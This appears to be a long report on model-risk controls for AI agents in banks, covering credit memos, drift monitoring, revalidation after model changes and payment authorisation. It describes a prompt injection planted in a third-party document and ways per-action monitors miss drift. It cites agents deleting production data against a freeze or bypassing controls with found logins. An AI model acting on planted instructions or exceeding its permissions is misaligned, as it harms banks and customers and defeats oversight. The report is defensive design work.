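- Authority is what it may do, from reading data to committing the bank to a transaction.
- Impact is the harm a failure would cause.
- Exposure is how often the agent runs and how open it is to outside users and data.
- Recoverability is how easily the bank can detect, contain and reverse a failure.

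Authority and impact matter most, and the other three amplify them. Tier 4 is the most critical, the reverse of the OCC's numbering.

| Tier | Typical uses | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistive | Summaries, internal search, drafts | Read-only access; a person reviews the output before acting on it |
| 2, bounded workflow | Internal automation, document processing | A list of approved tools with minimum permissions; approval before any outside effect |
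| 3, high-impact | Support for credit decisions, compliance work, messages to customers | Software that enforces permitted sequences and checks authority at every step; monitoring for drift |
| 4, critical autonomous | Autonomous transactions, control of infrastructure | No action without explicit permission; separate roles for approval and execution; immediate stop on a violation; rollback |

Szpruch and colleagues give no weights or scoring formula, so two banks could put the same agent in different tiers.

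A new use inherits the tests, thresholds and monitoring of the capabilities it reuses. It needs a full evaluation if it includes a new capability or combines existing ones in a materially new way. Otherwise the bank looks only at the added risk from greater agency, authority, impact or exposure, or from lower recoverability, compared with deployments it has already approved.

Suppose a bank has approved an agent that drafts credit memos, and now wants one that warns loan officers when a borrower is close to breaking a loan condition. The new agent retrieves accounts and calculates ratios in the same way as the first, and it only reads data, so it can inherit most of the first agent's approval. If it sends warnings directly to borrowers, its authority and impact increase. If it checks 5,000 borrowers every night instead of one on request, its exposure increases. If each warning overwrites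 the last, mistakes become harder to trace and recoverability falls.

The bank should compare each new use with the deployment that produced the evidence, much as the FDA compares updated devices with the original. If each new use is 20% busier than the last one approved, the fifth is about 2.5 times as busy as the original deployment.

### Who does the work, and what reopens an approval

The business unit is responsible for how the agent is used and for the results. It builds the tests and controls, proposes thresholds and runs the monitoring. Model-risk staff keep the catalogue of capabilities, set the standard of evidence, challenge the tests and approve the thresholds. Security and operations staff decide what each tool may access. They also confirm that every action with an outside effect passes through the controls, and that nobody can bypass the logs.

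This division could weaken effective challenge. Szpruch and colleagues acknowledge that model-risk staff who prescribe capabilities in too much detail become their designers, and then have to challenge their own work.

Updates to the model, tools, prompt or memory trigger retesting, as do expansions of authority, signs of drift, and incidents. The business unit reruns the required tests, and model-risk staff approve the new evidence. Changes to authority or to the permitted transitions always need formal approval, so lowering a refund limit should need it as well as raising one.

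The list doesn't name the runtime, so a change like the one behind Claude Code's caching fault would lead to new tests only if the bank counted it as a change to memory. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a later proposal that Szpruch co-wrote, covers such changes. Its list of changes that ordinarily void an approval includes any change to the model or harness that can alter tested behaviour, the removal of a critical control, and new paths for delegating work.

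The amount of retesting also depends on how the bank divides the work into capabilities. In the credit-memo example, drafting and release are separate capabilities. In a second example, which shows how three workflows share a catalogue, they form a single capability, so rewording the drafting prompt would also reopen the validation of the release controls.

### The credit memo, step by step

In a hypothetical example from Szpruch and colleagues, Company A applies for a revolving credit facility, a loan it can draw on and repay repeatedly, and an agent drafts the memo that the bank uses to decide. They ran no agent and report no error rates, and they describe their companion website, *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI*, as a demonstration for educational purposes.

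| Step | Condition for moving on | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, s₀ to s₁ | Approved source, recent accounts, enough alignment with the task | Escalate with the retrieved evidence |
| Calculation, s₁ to s₂ | A deterministic calculator confirms the ratios, and confidence is high enough | Escalate with a record of the discrepancy |
| Drafting, s₂ to s₃ | Verified evidence supports every claim | Block the draft |
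| Human approval, s₃ to s₄ | The log contains an authenticated approval | The memo stays unapproved |
| Release, s₄ to s₅ | The memo is in the approved state | No release |

Retrieval finds audited accounts that are 26 months old, while the bank's policy allows at most 18. An agent that has this limit only in its prompt may miss the problem when more recent dates appear elsewhere in the text. Software that compares the accounts' age with the limit will reject them every time, provided it has the right date. But if a language model supplies that date and extracts the document's print date instead, the software will approve the old accounts.

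In the calculation, the agent counts some earnings twice and reports a coverage ratio of 2.82 instead of 1.82. The example includes no underlying figures, but one common ratio divides EBITDA, earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, by the interest bill. To get EBITDA, an analyst starts with net profit and adds back the other items. Suppose the interest bill is $10 million and everything else comes to $8.2 million:

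correct ratio = (8.2 + 10) / 10 = 1.82

interest added back twice = (8.2 + 10 + 10) / 10 = 2.82

This mistake raises the ratio by exactly 1 for any company. If the bank requires a ratio of at least 2, the mistake turns a refusal into a pass. A second language model may accept 2.82 because the figure looks plausible. A calculator that starts from the separate items will expose the error, but one that receives $28.2 million as the finished EBITDA figure will also return 2.82, so the bank also has to validate how the agent extracts the inputs.

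While drafting, the agent reads a third-party document containing a planted sentence, which states that the credit committee has approved the loan and that the agent should release the memo. The sentence can't move the work to the approved state, because transitions depend on logged events, not on what the model reads. Planted text could still influence the draft, however. An instruction to leave out a lawsuit might succeed, because every claim left in the memo would have evidence behind it. The bank therefore needs to check for missing facts as well as unsupported claims.

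The human approval has to be an authenticated record, so a message that someone "confirmed verbally" doesn't count. The record proves who approved the memo, but not that they read it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and occasionally giving them one with a deliberate error that software will block before it does harm. Here the bank could send a reviewer a test memo with the 2.82 ratio and see whether they approve it.

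The control on release doesn't depend on the model resisting persuasion, because δ contains no release transition from s₃. The memo can be released only from s₄, which can be reached only through a logged approval. An agent that wrongly treats the memo as approved can request its release from s₃, but the runtime has no transition to execute. Jason Lemkin's code freeze at Replit lacked this kind of enforcement.

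The attribute "verified" has two meanings. At s₂ it means that the calculator has confirmed the ratios, and at s₄ that a person has approved the memo. If a programmer wrote the release check as "verified equals 1" and forgot to reset the attribute after the calculation, the software would release unapproved memos unless it also blocked the transition that the proposal omits. Separate fields for calculation and approval would be safer.

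A missing transition also blocks only the actions that go through the transition system. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a study of software that sits between agents and outside services, points out that a caller with its own credentials for a service can bypass such controls. If the memo agent finds an email login in a shared folder, it can send the memo without requesting a release. The coding agent that wiped a production database had found its login in much the same way. Szpruch and colleagues therefore have security staff check every route to an outside effect before the agent goes live.

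### Thresholds and the scores behind them

Dates and ratios suit a fixed rule because software can check them exactly. Alignment and confidence are harder to check because they require judgement, such as deciding whether the evidence supports a claim that Company A has "experienced management". A rule that applies the same threshold every time will also repeat any misjudgement.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) tests how well several scores that a bank might use for this purpose separate right answers from wrong ones. The test used 10,705 answers from a small open-weight model, about 80% of them correct. When the model scored its own answers, a threshold of 0.5 let nearly all of them through, and 82% of those that passed were correct, only slightly more than without the check. When the model judged its answers in a separate step,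 it used only 13 different scores for all 10,705, which left few places to set a threshold.

Both scores looked good on a common test of calibration, which compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. They were off by about seven percentage points on average. But a score of 80% for every answer would have been almost perfectly calibrated here, and would not have helped the bank tell which answers to check. A validator who checks only calibration can therefore approve a confidence score that is useless as a control.

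The best score came from a small classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained to read the model's internal state. At the same threshold, 95% of the answers it let through were correct, and it let through 76% of all the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, that means:

- about 650 pass, of which 32 are wrong;
- about 350 go to a person, of which more than half are right.

This is a real improvement, but 32 unnoticed errors may be too many for credit decisions. Nearly all the questions were also of one kind, where a given passage contained the answer. On 164 questions of another kind, the classifier did no better than the model's own judgement.

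A classifier like this is also specific to one model, so the bank would have to retrain it and choose a new threshold after an upgrade. Suppliers of rented models rarely provide the internal state. Even for a score that works with any model, the threshold in the inventory can stay at 0.8 while the share of wrong answers above it changes.

Scores for whole tasks have a similar weakness. In *GAUGE* (2026), which examines language models as judges of agents, runs with higher scores succeeded more often overall. But in one set of tests, runs that scored 4 or 5 out of 7 succeeded slightly less often than runs that scored 3, though there were too few of these runs to show a real reversal. A bank that raised its threshold from 3 to 5 on this evidence could send more work to people without reducing the number of failures it lets through.

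Szpruch and colleagues anticipate much of this objection. They don't accept a language model's judgement as the main control where mistakes have serious consequences. They want exact methods for numbers and logic, and they treat any control that software can't evaluate deterministically as advice, with the bank recording the remaining risk. They also warn that badly set thresholds can slow work down without making it safer. This answers the objection for the accounts and the coverage ratio, but not for alignment and confidence, because they never explain how to calculate either, and the rule for each step depends on both.

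### Drift across permitted paths

An agent can change a good deal without taking a forbidden step. It may begin to prefer shorter paths, rely more on one source, or abstain less often. Szpruch and colleagues call this orchestration drift and want banks to monitor it separately from changes in the data or in the model's accuracy.

To see it, the bank needs comparable records of many runs. Szpruch and colleagues use the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. A trace consists of spans, each covering one piece of work. In the credit memo, retrieval would be a span that records the version of the capability, the source and the permission used, with a smaller span inside it for each database query. Checks and approvals appear as events within the spans. An investigator can follow one memo through its trace, and an analyst can count how often each path occurs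 across thousands of memos.

Suppose that at approval the agent consulted two independent sources for 70% of memos, used one for 25% and escalated 5%. Six months later the figures are 30%, 68% and 2%. Policy allows all three paths, so every trace passes. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the bank Santander's AI laboratory, offers a measure for such cases:

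M = 1 − D_JS(observed, expected) / log 2

D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. M is 1 if the agent takes each path as often as expected, and 0 if the observed and expected paths have nothing in common. In this example M is about 0.86. With 200 memos, chance alone would usually leave it above 0.99, so something has changed. The change may be in the borrowers rather than the agent, since a run of small companies with only one source of accounts would have the same effect. M can also miss a harmful change that doesn't affect the total for each path, such as the agent checking two sources for safe borrowers and one for risky ones.

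In a simulation, the Santander researchers compared this measure with a simple count of prohibited actions. Their measure gave a median warning of 65 steps before violations passed the limit, while the count gave 12. They had designed the simulated agent to change its mix of permitted actions first and break rules later, so the result applies only to drift that develops in that order.

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) proves that a monitor that judges each action separately against fixed rules can't tell whether an agent still behaves as it did at approval. In the paper's simulation, the share of low-risk tools fell from 72% to 26% without a violation, but the agent had no forbidden tool to call, so the absence of violations means little. The proof also doesn't apply directly to Szpruch and colleagues' framework, because its rules cover sequences of actions as well, such as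 a ban on writing after the agent has handled sensitive data.

A rule about sequences doesn't solve the underlying problem, because it still judges one run at a time, and using a single source is acceptable in any one memo. Only a comparison across runs can show that it has become the usual practice. Detection may also be slow. Fernandez's measure needed between 9 and 258 steps after the drift began, so a bank that drafts ten memos a week could wait months.

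Szpruch and colleagues' description of drift as "prevented" in the credit-memo example seems to contradict their own warning, but it refers to a growing share of unauthorised releases, which the missing transition does prevent. The missing transition has no effect on the choice between one source and two, so they rely on monitoring for that, with persistent drift as a change trigger. A bank should also make this comparison after every change of model, because replacing the model alone altered compliance in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

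### When validated parts fail together

The most serious doubt about the proposal is whether a bank can save work by testing a combination of capabilities only lightly once each has passed its own tests. Suppose retrieval returns two current documents from approved sources, an annual report in euros and a loan schedule in dollars. The calculator correctly divides one figure by the other, and the draft cites both. The coverage ratio is wrong because the currencies differ, even though each capability has done what its tests require.

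Combining capabilities can also create new powers. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone, if the result requires something from each. For example, a capability that reads confidential files and another that sends outside messages can together leak a file. The proof shows only that this can happen, but *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) gives some idea of how often. It scanned all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 add-on skills for agents, each of which had passed a safety inspection. The scan flagged 22% of the pairs, and an audit judged roughly one in five of the flagged risks to be real. That still leaves about 14,000 risks that inspecting one skill at a time would miss. Public add-ons probably vary more in quality than the capabilities in a bank's own catalogue.

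Rules about sequences are a good defence against the combinations a bank has thought of. A catalogue of 12 capabilities has 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, even ignoring order, so the bank will have to concentrate on those that involve sensitive data, money or outside messages.

Some failures appear only in results across many customers. The Santander researchers simulated 200 credit components and two groups of equally creditworthy applicants, one of which had short credit histories. Every component treated applicants with the same cautious risk score alike, so each passed its own fairness check. But the score fell when an applicant's history was uncertain, and the components became more cautious in response to shared losses. The gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points while every component kept passing its check. A monitor that tracked the overall gap and restricted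 the components held it near 5 points, though in the simulation the monitor could measure the gap directly and act immediately. The effects might be much smaller at real lenders, but testing each capability separately would not reveal them.

Pooled evidence can also hide a weakness. If retrieval works well in thousands of identity checks but less well in a smaller number of credit cases, the average can still look good. When many agents share a capability or a model, one bad update can affect them all. For this reason, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* allows no credit for diversification among agents that share a base model.

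Szpruch and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities can interact in ways that separate tests don't reveal. Their programme includes testing the assembled workflow under normal and hostile conditions before it goes live, and banks can set stricter thresholds for credit than for other uses. They also concede that gaps in the traces weaken every control, and that complete traces can't make up for a badly written policy.

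They can't yet show how much work reuse would save. They expect the number of distinct capabilities to grow much more slowly than the number of uses, but they offer no data from a bank. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* is more cautious. It accepts pooled evidence as a way to reduce costs, but requires a separate assessment of each deployed combination and leaves open how to combine evidence from reusable parts without overstating confidence in the whole. A bank could sensibly reuse its tests of retrieval and calculation now, as long as it still tests complete memos from retrieval to release and repeats those tests whenever a shared capability changes.

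## Proposals to suspend or narrow an agent's authority when its configuration changes

Repeating those tests takes time, so the bank has to decide what its agents may do in the meantime. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), who also proposed the version-controlled inventory, would stop an agent completely when its model version changes. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, would take away only the permissions that were based on tests of the old version.

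### Suspension after a new model version

In Narayanan and Nagaraj's design, the inventory decides whether an agent can run at all. An agent without the status "validated" can't execute, even if its software is installed and working. The inventory system asks the provider for the current model version every hour for agents in Tier 1 (the most critical), every day for Tier 2 and every week for Tier 3. When the version changes, it does the following:

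1. It suspends the agent at once and marks it as awaiting revalidation.
2. It discards the agent's behavioural baseline and clears the record of its recent runs.
3. It puts the agent through validation again, which produces a new baseline and a new threshold for drift.
4. It reinstates the agent only if the agent passes.

Nobody may waive these steps for Tiers 1 and 2, so a great deal depends on the tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj calculate it from a score:

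R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the harm a wrong output could cause, from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 to 5. T is the sum of the weights for the agent's tools, capped at 20. The weights range from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible action. Tier 2 starts at 15.2 and Tier 1 at 28.5.

The online shop's refund agent might score 4 for autonomy, because nobody reviews its routine payments, and about 10 for its tools. With an impact of 4, R is 13.6 and the agent falls in Tier 3. With an impact of 5, R is 16 and it moves to Tier 2. One point on the ten-point impact scale decides whether the ban on waivers applies. The head of the business line sets the impact score, with the chief risk officer's signature, and has an obvious reason to prefer the lower one.

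The bank should tie the suspension to the version the agent runs. As written, the rule starts when a provider releases a new version, but a release changes nothing for an agent that stays on a fixed older one. The bank should also decide what happens to agents that use a suspended agent's output. In this design, an agent that fails validation blocks every agent downstream of it, but the blocking rule does not mention suspended agents.

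### How the baseline and threshold work

The baseline, which Narayanan and Nagaraj call the Golden Path, describes how the agent normally reasons. During validation, the system records the reasoning the model writes before each action and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers used to compare texts. The baseline is the average of these embeddings. A Tier 1 agent needs at least 500 validation runs, a Tier 2 agent 200 and a Tier 3 agent 50. The runs must cover the agent's documented tasks, including unusual and hostile inputs, and must not vary too widely. Validators must read at least 10% of the runs and mark the reasoning as acceptable.

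In production, the system compares the baseline g with p, the average embedding of the latest 100 runs:

D = 1 − (g · p) / (|g| |p|)

D is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction and 1 if they have nothing in common. Even an unchanged agent will score slightly above 0, because 100 runs never match the baseline exactly. To find out how far above, the system works only with the validation runs. For a Tier 1 agent:

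1. It draws 500 runs at random, allowing repeats, and averages them.
2. It draws another 100 in the same way and averages those.
3. It calculates D between the two averages.
4. It repeats this 1,000 times and sets the threshold at the value that 95% of the results stay below.

The threshold has to be set using the same sample sizes as in production. A common shortcut is to split the 500 runs into two halves of 250 and compare them. The random variation in that comparison is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008, while in production it is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. The shortcut therefore sets the threshold too low, and in Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation it flagged unchanged Tier 1 agents about 90% of the time.

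If D exceeds the threshold by up to 50%, a person reviews some of the agent's recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. If D exceeds the threshold by more than 50%, or a Tier 1 review remains unresolved after two days, the system takes the agent offline.

In the simulation, all ten unchanged agents stayed below their thresholds, and the seven with deliberate drift exceeded theirs by a factor of 3.3 to 8.3. But the simulation used artificial embeddings, large drift and no language model. It also didn't include a change of model version, so there is no evidence yet of how often the suspension rule would prevent harm or how long agents would stay offline.

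An average can also hide a rare failure. If 2% of an agent's runs switched to reasoning unrelated to the baseline, D would rise by only about 0.0002, compared with Tier 1 thresholds of about 0.02 in the simulation. Those runs could be the ones in which the agent pays the same customer twice. Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that the reasoning a model writes down isn't always what produced its answer. They treat a large shift as a reason for review and keep separate tests of behaviour.

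Discarding the baseline after an upgrade makes sense, because a new model may word the same reasoning differently. But D then can't measure whether the new version behaves worse than the old one, so the validation tests have to check that.

### Narrowing authority when evidence no longer applies

Shajari starts from a ceiling, the most that a person or organisation is willing to let the agent do. Below it, the agent holds only the authority that current evidence supports. The system records which tests support which claims about the agent, and which claims each permission needs. One such chain might be:

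model M1 → test 17 → "the model is reliable enough" → permission to place live orders

The design separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies. If the owner replaces M1 with M2, test 17 is still an accurate record of how M1 performed, but it doesn't support a claim about M2. Unless other evidence supports that claim, the agent loses the permissions that depend on it.

In Shajari's trading example, M2 has had less testing than M1. The first trader's policy lets the agent keep analysing shares and recommending trades, but not place orders. A second trader with a different tolerance for risk might allow limited paper trading, which uses no real money, or require a person to approve each order. Both traders have the same evidence about M2 but differ in what they are prepared to let it do.

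A queued order could still be executed after the agent loses its permission. To prevent this, the system numbers each state of the agent's authority and attaches the current number to every order it authorises. If an order carries number 41 and the current number is 42, the execution software rejects the order, and the agent has to request authorisation again.

Shajari built the design into an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In one test, replacing the model narrowed the agent's authority, as intended, though the paper doesn't give the limits before and after. A fuller test kept the model and changed the market from normal conditions to ones the evidence did not cover. The largest permitted order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and the agent could only propose orders, not trade live. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its authority.

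Another test applied two policies to the same change in conditions, again without changing the model:

| After the change | Cautious policy | Risk-tolerant policy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest order | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Live trading | No | Yes |
| What the agent may do | Propose orders | Place orders itself |

The program also ignored an irrelevant change to a dashboard's colours and rejected an outdated order before it reached the broker. These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules prevent losses. Shajari developed both the control software added to the trading program and its tests, and has applied for patents on parts of the approach. With a real broker, authority could change after the final check but before the broker accepts the order.

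Narrowing an agent's authority allows more useful work to continue than suspending it, but requires a complete record of what each test depends on. If the record for test 17 lists the model version but not the runtime, a runtime change like the one behind Claude Code's caching fault would not narrow the agent's authority. Suspension doesn't require anyone to predict which tests a new model would undermine.

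The two designs may also differ less in practice than they appear to. Nearly all the evidence about an agent's judgement comes from tests of its model, so swapping the model could remove most permissions at once. Only permissions that never needed much evidence would remain, such as reading accounts or drafting text for a person to check.

Shajari suggests returning authority in stages, from simulation to small live orders and then to larger ones. Success at one stage is only partial evidence for the next, since paper trading can't show how the agent's orders would move the price. The agent may ask for more authority, but it can't judge its own evidence. The experiments did not test this gradual return.

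### Which decisions changed

Neither design settles how much worse a new version may be before the bank should refuse it. The drift statistic in *RADE*, the share of requests for which two versions choose different types of outcome, gives the bank somewhere to start. Suppose a bank tries two candidate versions of its card-dispute agent on the same 1,000 requests:

| Change from the current version | Candidate A | Candidate B |
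|---|---|---|
| From paying to escalating | 28 | 2 |
| From escalating to paying | 2 | 28 |
| No change of type | 970 | 970 |
| Drift statistic | 3% | 3% |

Candidate A will take some staff time, but Candidate B will pay 28 claims that people used to examine, which is much more serious for an agent that moves money. The statistic is the same for both, so the bank has to look at the direction of each change. It could then adopt B but keep sending claims like those 28 to people.

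The statistic misses changes within one type of outcome, such as a credit for the wrong amount, so *RADE* recommends scoring answers for correctness as well. It also recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests, to allow comparison with earlier versions, and on a fresh set that reflects changed conditions.

*RADE* allows a bank to weigh unnecessary escalations against the money an agent saves, but it calls for a maximum probability of severe failure that applies however much the agent saves. That limit should hold for each affected group of customers as well as on average. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so a bank would have to choose the limits itself.

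### Forty agents and one update

The choice between suspending and narrowing looks different when many agents share a model. Suppose a bank has 40 agents on one rented model, and each handles 500 cases a day. Each agent needs about 750 runs on the new version, enough to detect a fall in compliance from 97% to 94%, roughly the gap Kang and colleagues found between two models. One update then calls for

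40 × 750 = 30,000 runs

If a run takes two minutes and the bank can do 50 at a time, the tests take 20 hours of computing, which is manageable. Reading the runs takes longer. If all 40 agents were in Tier 1, validators would have to read at least 50 runs for each new baseline, or at least 2,000 in all. At five minutes each, that would take four people a full working week.

The table compares four choices over that week. It assumes that the new version complies three percentage points less often than the old version, and that staff comply as often as the old version did.

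| Choice | Cases that staff must handle | Extra cases that break a rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend all 40 agents | 100,000 | 0 | Enough trained staff |
| Keep running on the new version | 0 | 3,000 | Nothing |
| Stay on the old version | 0 | 0 | A supplier that still offers it |
| Give the new version 5% of cases | 0 | 150 | Both versions at once |

Suspending everything is hard to defend here. At ten minutes a case, the bank would need nearly 500 people to do the agents' work, and it has probably moved or dismissed many of those who used to do it. Customers would wait for refunds, and fraud checks might stop. But running all 40 agents on an untested version is riskier than the table shows, because a new version could also fail in ways that the 97% and 94% figures don't measure.

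Staying on the old version while testing the new one is the best choice if the supplier allows it. Rolling back after a switch is harder because the agents may have used the new model to write notes that the old one reads less well, and a rollback cannot recover a payment that has already been sent.

The two designs also handle a rollback differently. In Shajari's, the old tests apply again as soon as the old model returns, so the agent can recover its authority quickly. Narayanan and Nagaraj's system discards the old baseline, so the agent would need another full validation. A bank that adopts their rule should instead archive each baseline with its model version.

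A staged release is good at catching common faults but can miss rare ones. If the new version receives 5% of cases, it handles 1,000 a day. If it makes a forbidden payment once in 200 cases, the bank should see about five forbidden payments on the first day, compared with 100 if every agent had switched. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one that day is about 10%. The bank also can't stage a change that the supplier makes without notice, because every agent receives it at the same time.

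When the old version is gone, the bank can start with the agents that can move money, perhaps only four of the 40. Testing those four takes 3,000 runs, or two hours, and reading their baselines takes four people about half a day. The bank could suspend only those four agents' payments for about a day, while the other 36 agents continue to read files and draft text for people to check. This is close to what Shajari proposes, and it gives most of the protection of a full suspension with a small fraction of the disruption.

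Some of the 40 test results will also be wrong. If nothing has changed, about two agents will still appear to have changed, given a 5% false-alarm rate. If all 40 have become three points less compliant, the tests will miss about eight of them, because a 750-run test detects a fall of that size only 80% of the time. The bank should look at all the results together before it reinstates the agents that passed, because if 32 agents are worse on the same new model, the other eight probably are too.

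The bank might reduce the work by letting agents inherit approval for parts they share, as Szpruch and colleagues propose.

### Why agents that share a model fail together

Suppose each of the bank's 40 agents has a 5% chance of becoming harmful after an update. On average, two will become harmful. If the agents become harmful independently, the chance of ten or more doing so at once is about one in 50,000. But if the cause is a flaw in the shared model that affects every agent, there is a 5% chance that all 40 become harmful on the same day. The average is two in both cases, so a risk report that gave only the average would not show the difference.

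Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, call a bad update that reaches all agents a common shock, and show mathematically that adding more agents on the same model doesn't dilute it. In their model, cutting the links between agents limits how far one agent's failure spreads but doesn't help against a common shock. Both are Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, and Nagaraj also co-wrote the suspension proposal.

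The paper also argues that monitoring can't protect against an irreversible action and that only prevention works. This follows partly from its assumption that a review can't intercept such an action. If a bank holds each payment until a person approves it, that counts as prevention in the paper's sense. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how large the risk is for a real bank.

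*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten agents on the same model forecast the answers to 50 questions. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less than the 70.2% for one agent working alone. Their errors had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. By the same formula that discounts repeated runs of one test scenario, ten such agents count as about 1.40 independent ones, and 40 count as only 1.45. A bank that has three agents on one model check each other's work may therefore be getting little more than one opinion. The bank's 40 agents do different jobs, so their errors are probably less alike than those of agents answering the same question.

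In financial markets, agents react to prices that other agents have just moved. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) shows that this feedback can make shared errors build up over time, and that making each agent more capable doesn't always make the market safer.

Using models from several suppliers helps, but less than it would if the models were independent. In the forecasting experiment, the correlation between agents on different models was still 0.40, so ten of them were equivalent to about 2.2 independent agents. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance.

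*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Those figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because when an unexpected event happens, all forecasters miss in the same direction, however they reached their forecasts. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

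*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods. It warns that if all the agents use one model, their apparent variety could be "a single hidden bet", and it recommends using several models along with calculation software that doesn't depend on a language model. The software is probably the better safeguard for a bank's payments, because a fixed $200 limit holds whichever model fails.

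With a second model, the bank could also move its agents during a bad update, but only if it had already tested them on that model. Testing all 40 agents would take another 30,000 runs, and the bank would have to repeat them whenever the second supplier changed its model. Testing only the four agents that move money would take 3,000 runs.

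## Tracing one delegated payment from instruction to accepted outcome

Testing the four agents that move money shows the bank how they usually behave. When a customer disputes one payment, the bank also has to find out who allowed it, which rules the agent followed and what changed before the money left. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) proposes a design in which an agent assesses a payment and the bank's software decides whether to commit it. At commitment, the bank admits the payment and books it against its limits. Dispatch, the attempt to deliver the payment instruction, comes afterwards.

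### Separate permissions

The paper's main example is a payment of 60 units, with invented amounts and times. Say that a business customer wants to pay a new supplier. The payment needs three permissions from the start:

- The customer's instruction allows the bank to take this amount from this account for this supplier.
- The bank's mandate allows the agent to handle certain kinds of payment, for certain customers, until a set date, under a named policy and configuration.
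- The agent's runtime access consists of the logins and tools that let it reach the payment system.

None of these implies the others. A customer can't authorise the bank's agent to exceed the bank's limits. A working login doesn't mean the bank has agreed to a payment. Similarly, the Replit agent's login still let it delete data after Jason Lemkin had declared a freeze. If the customer cancels, there is nothing left to pay, even though the mandate and the login remain valid.

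An employee's approval is an additional permission that covers one payment. It can't make up for a missing instruction or an expired mandate. Recovery also needs its own authority. If the bank pays the wrong supplier, a second payment to correct the mistake is a new act, and the record of the first payment must stay unchanged.

### Conditions at commitment

An assessment can be correct and still be out of date by the time the bank pays. Kurz and colleagues therefore have the software check nine conditions at commitment:

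A = I ∧ S ∧ P ∧ Z ∧ C ∧ H ∧ ¬R ∧ K ∧ W

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A single failure puts the payment on hold.

| Condition | What must be true of the 60-unit payment |
|---|---|
| I, identity | The software can confirm which bank, employee and agent are acting |
| S, scope | The mandate is in date and covers this customer and this kind of payment |
| P, policy | The decision to pay complies with the bank's policy |
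| Z, evidence | The facts behind the payment, such as the supplier's account details, have the required support |
| C, configuration | The model, tools, prompt and rules match those in the mandate |
| H, human control | An employee has approved the payment, because it exceeds 50 units |
| ¬R, no withdrawal | Nobody has withdrawn the agent's authority |
| K, recovery | The bank can cover the losses the payment might cause |
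| W, recording | The system can write a record of the outcome |

The configuration condition doesn't name the runtime, so a runtime fault like the one in Claude Code would pass this check. A bank should add the runtime to the condition.

The payment must also fit under a cap that it shares with other payments. If c is the amount already used, v the new payment and B the cap, then

c + v ≤ B, here 20 + 60 = 80 ≤ 100

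The software checks the conditions, books the payment and writes the record in one indivisible step. Otherwise, competing payments could together exceed the cap, as transfers exceeded the budget in Peng and Wu's tests.

The recovery condition is stricter than a comparison of totals, because some reserves can cover only certain losses. In the paper's stress scenario, existing payments could lose 4 units and the new one 6. The bank has a general reserve of 6 and a restricted reserve of 4 that covers only the existing payments, so it can cover both losses. If the general reserve were 4 and the restricted one 6, the total would still be 10, but only 4 units would be available for the new payment's possible loss of 6.

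For some payments, a bank may let an employee monitor the agent instead of approving each one. This counts as control only if the employee can notice a problem, assess it and stop the payment before it is committed.

The design assumes that withdrawing authority changes the same state that the software checks. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested a case where it doesn't. They withdrew a permission stored by eight gateways (the points through which an agent's tool calls pass). One server received and saved the withdrawal, but a deliberate network fault kept it from forwarding the withdrawal to its four gateways, which then let through 112 of 225 calls. That share follows from how the researchers divided the calls, so it doesn't predict how often this would happen in a bank. The test does show that a receipt for a withdrawal is poor evidence that the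 withdrawal is in force.

### What an approval covers

In Kurz and colleagues' simulation, an approval specifies the request, amount, mandate, policy, configuration and decision state, which is the version of the evidence and circumstances on which the employee relied. It also has an expiry time. The approval is no longer valid if any of the specified items has materially changed by the time the payment is committed.

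| Change after approval | New approval needed? |
|---|---|
| The amount rises from 60 to 65 | Yes, because it is a different act |
| The supplier's account details change | Yes, because the evidence has changed |
| The bank issues a new payment policy | Yes |
| The agent gets a new model version, prompt or tool | Yes, and the mandate must cover the new configuration |
| Another payment uses 10 units of the shared cap | No, the software only repeats the check on the cap |

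The last row keeps the design practical because the cap changes constantly in a busy bank, and employees would never finish if each change cancelled every waiting approval.

An approval can also lapse while what it covers stays the same. In an example from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), an agent is approved to update a support ticket. The approval is then superseded, but the ticket remains at version 7, so software that checks only the ticket lets the update through. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a design for coding agents, makes each approval a receipt that works once, for one version and one environment, so approval of one version of a plan doesn't cover the next, even if the surrounding conversation looks the same.

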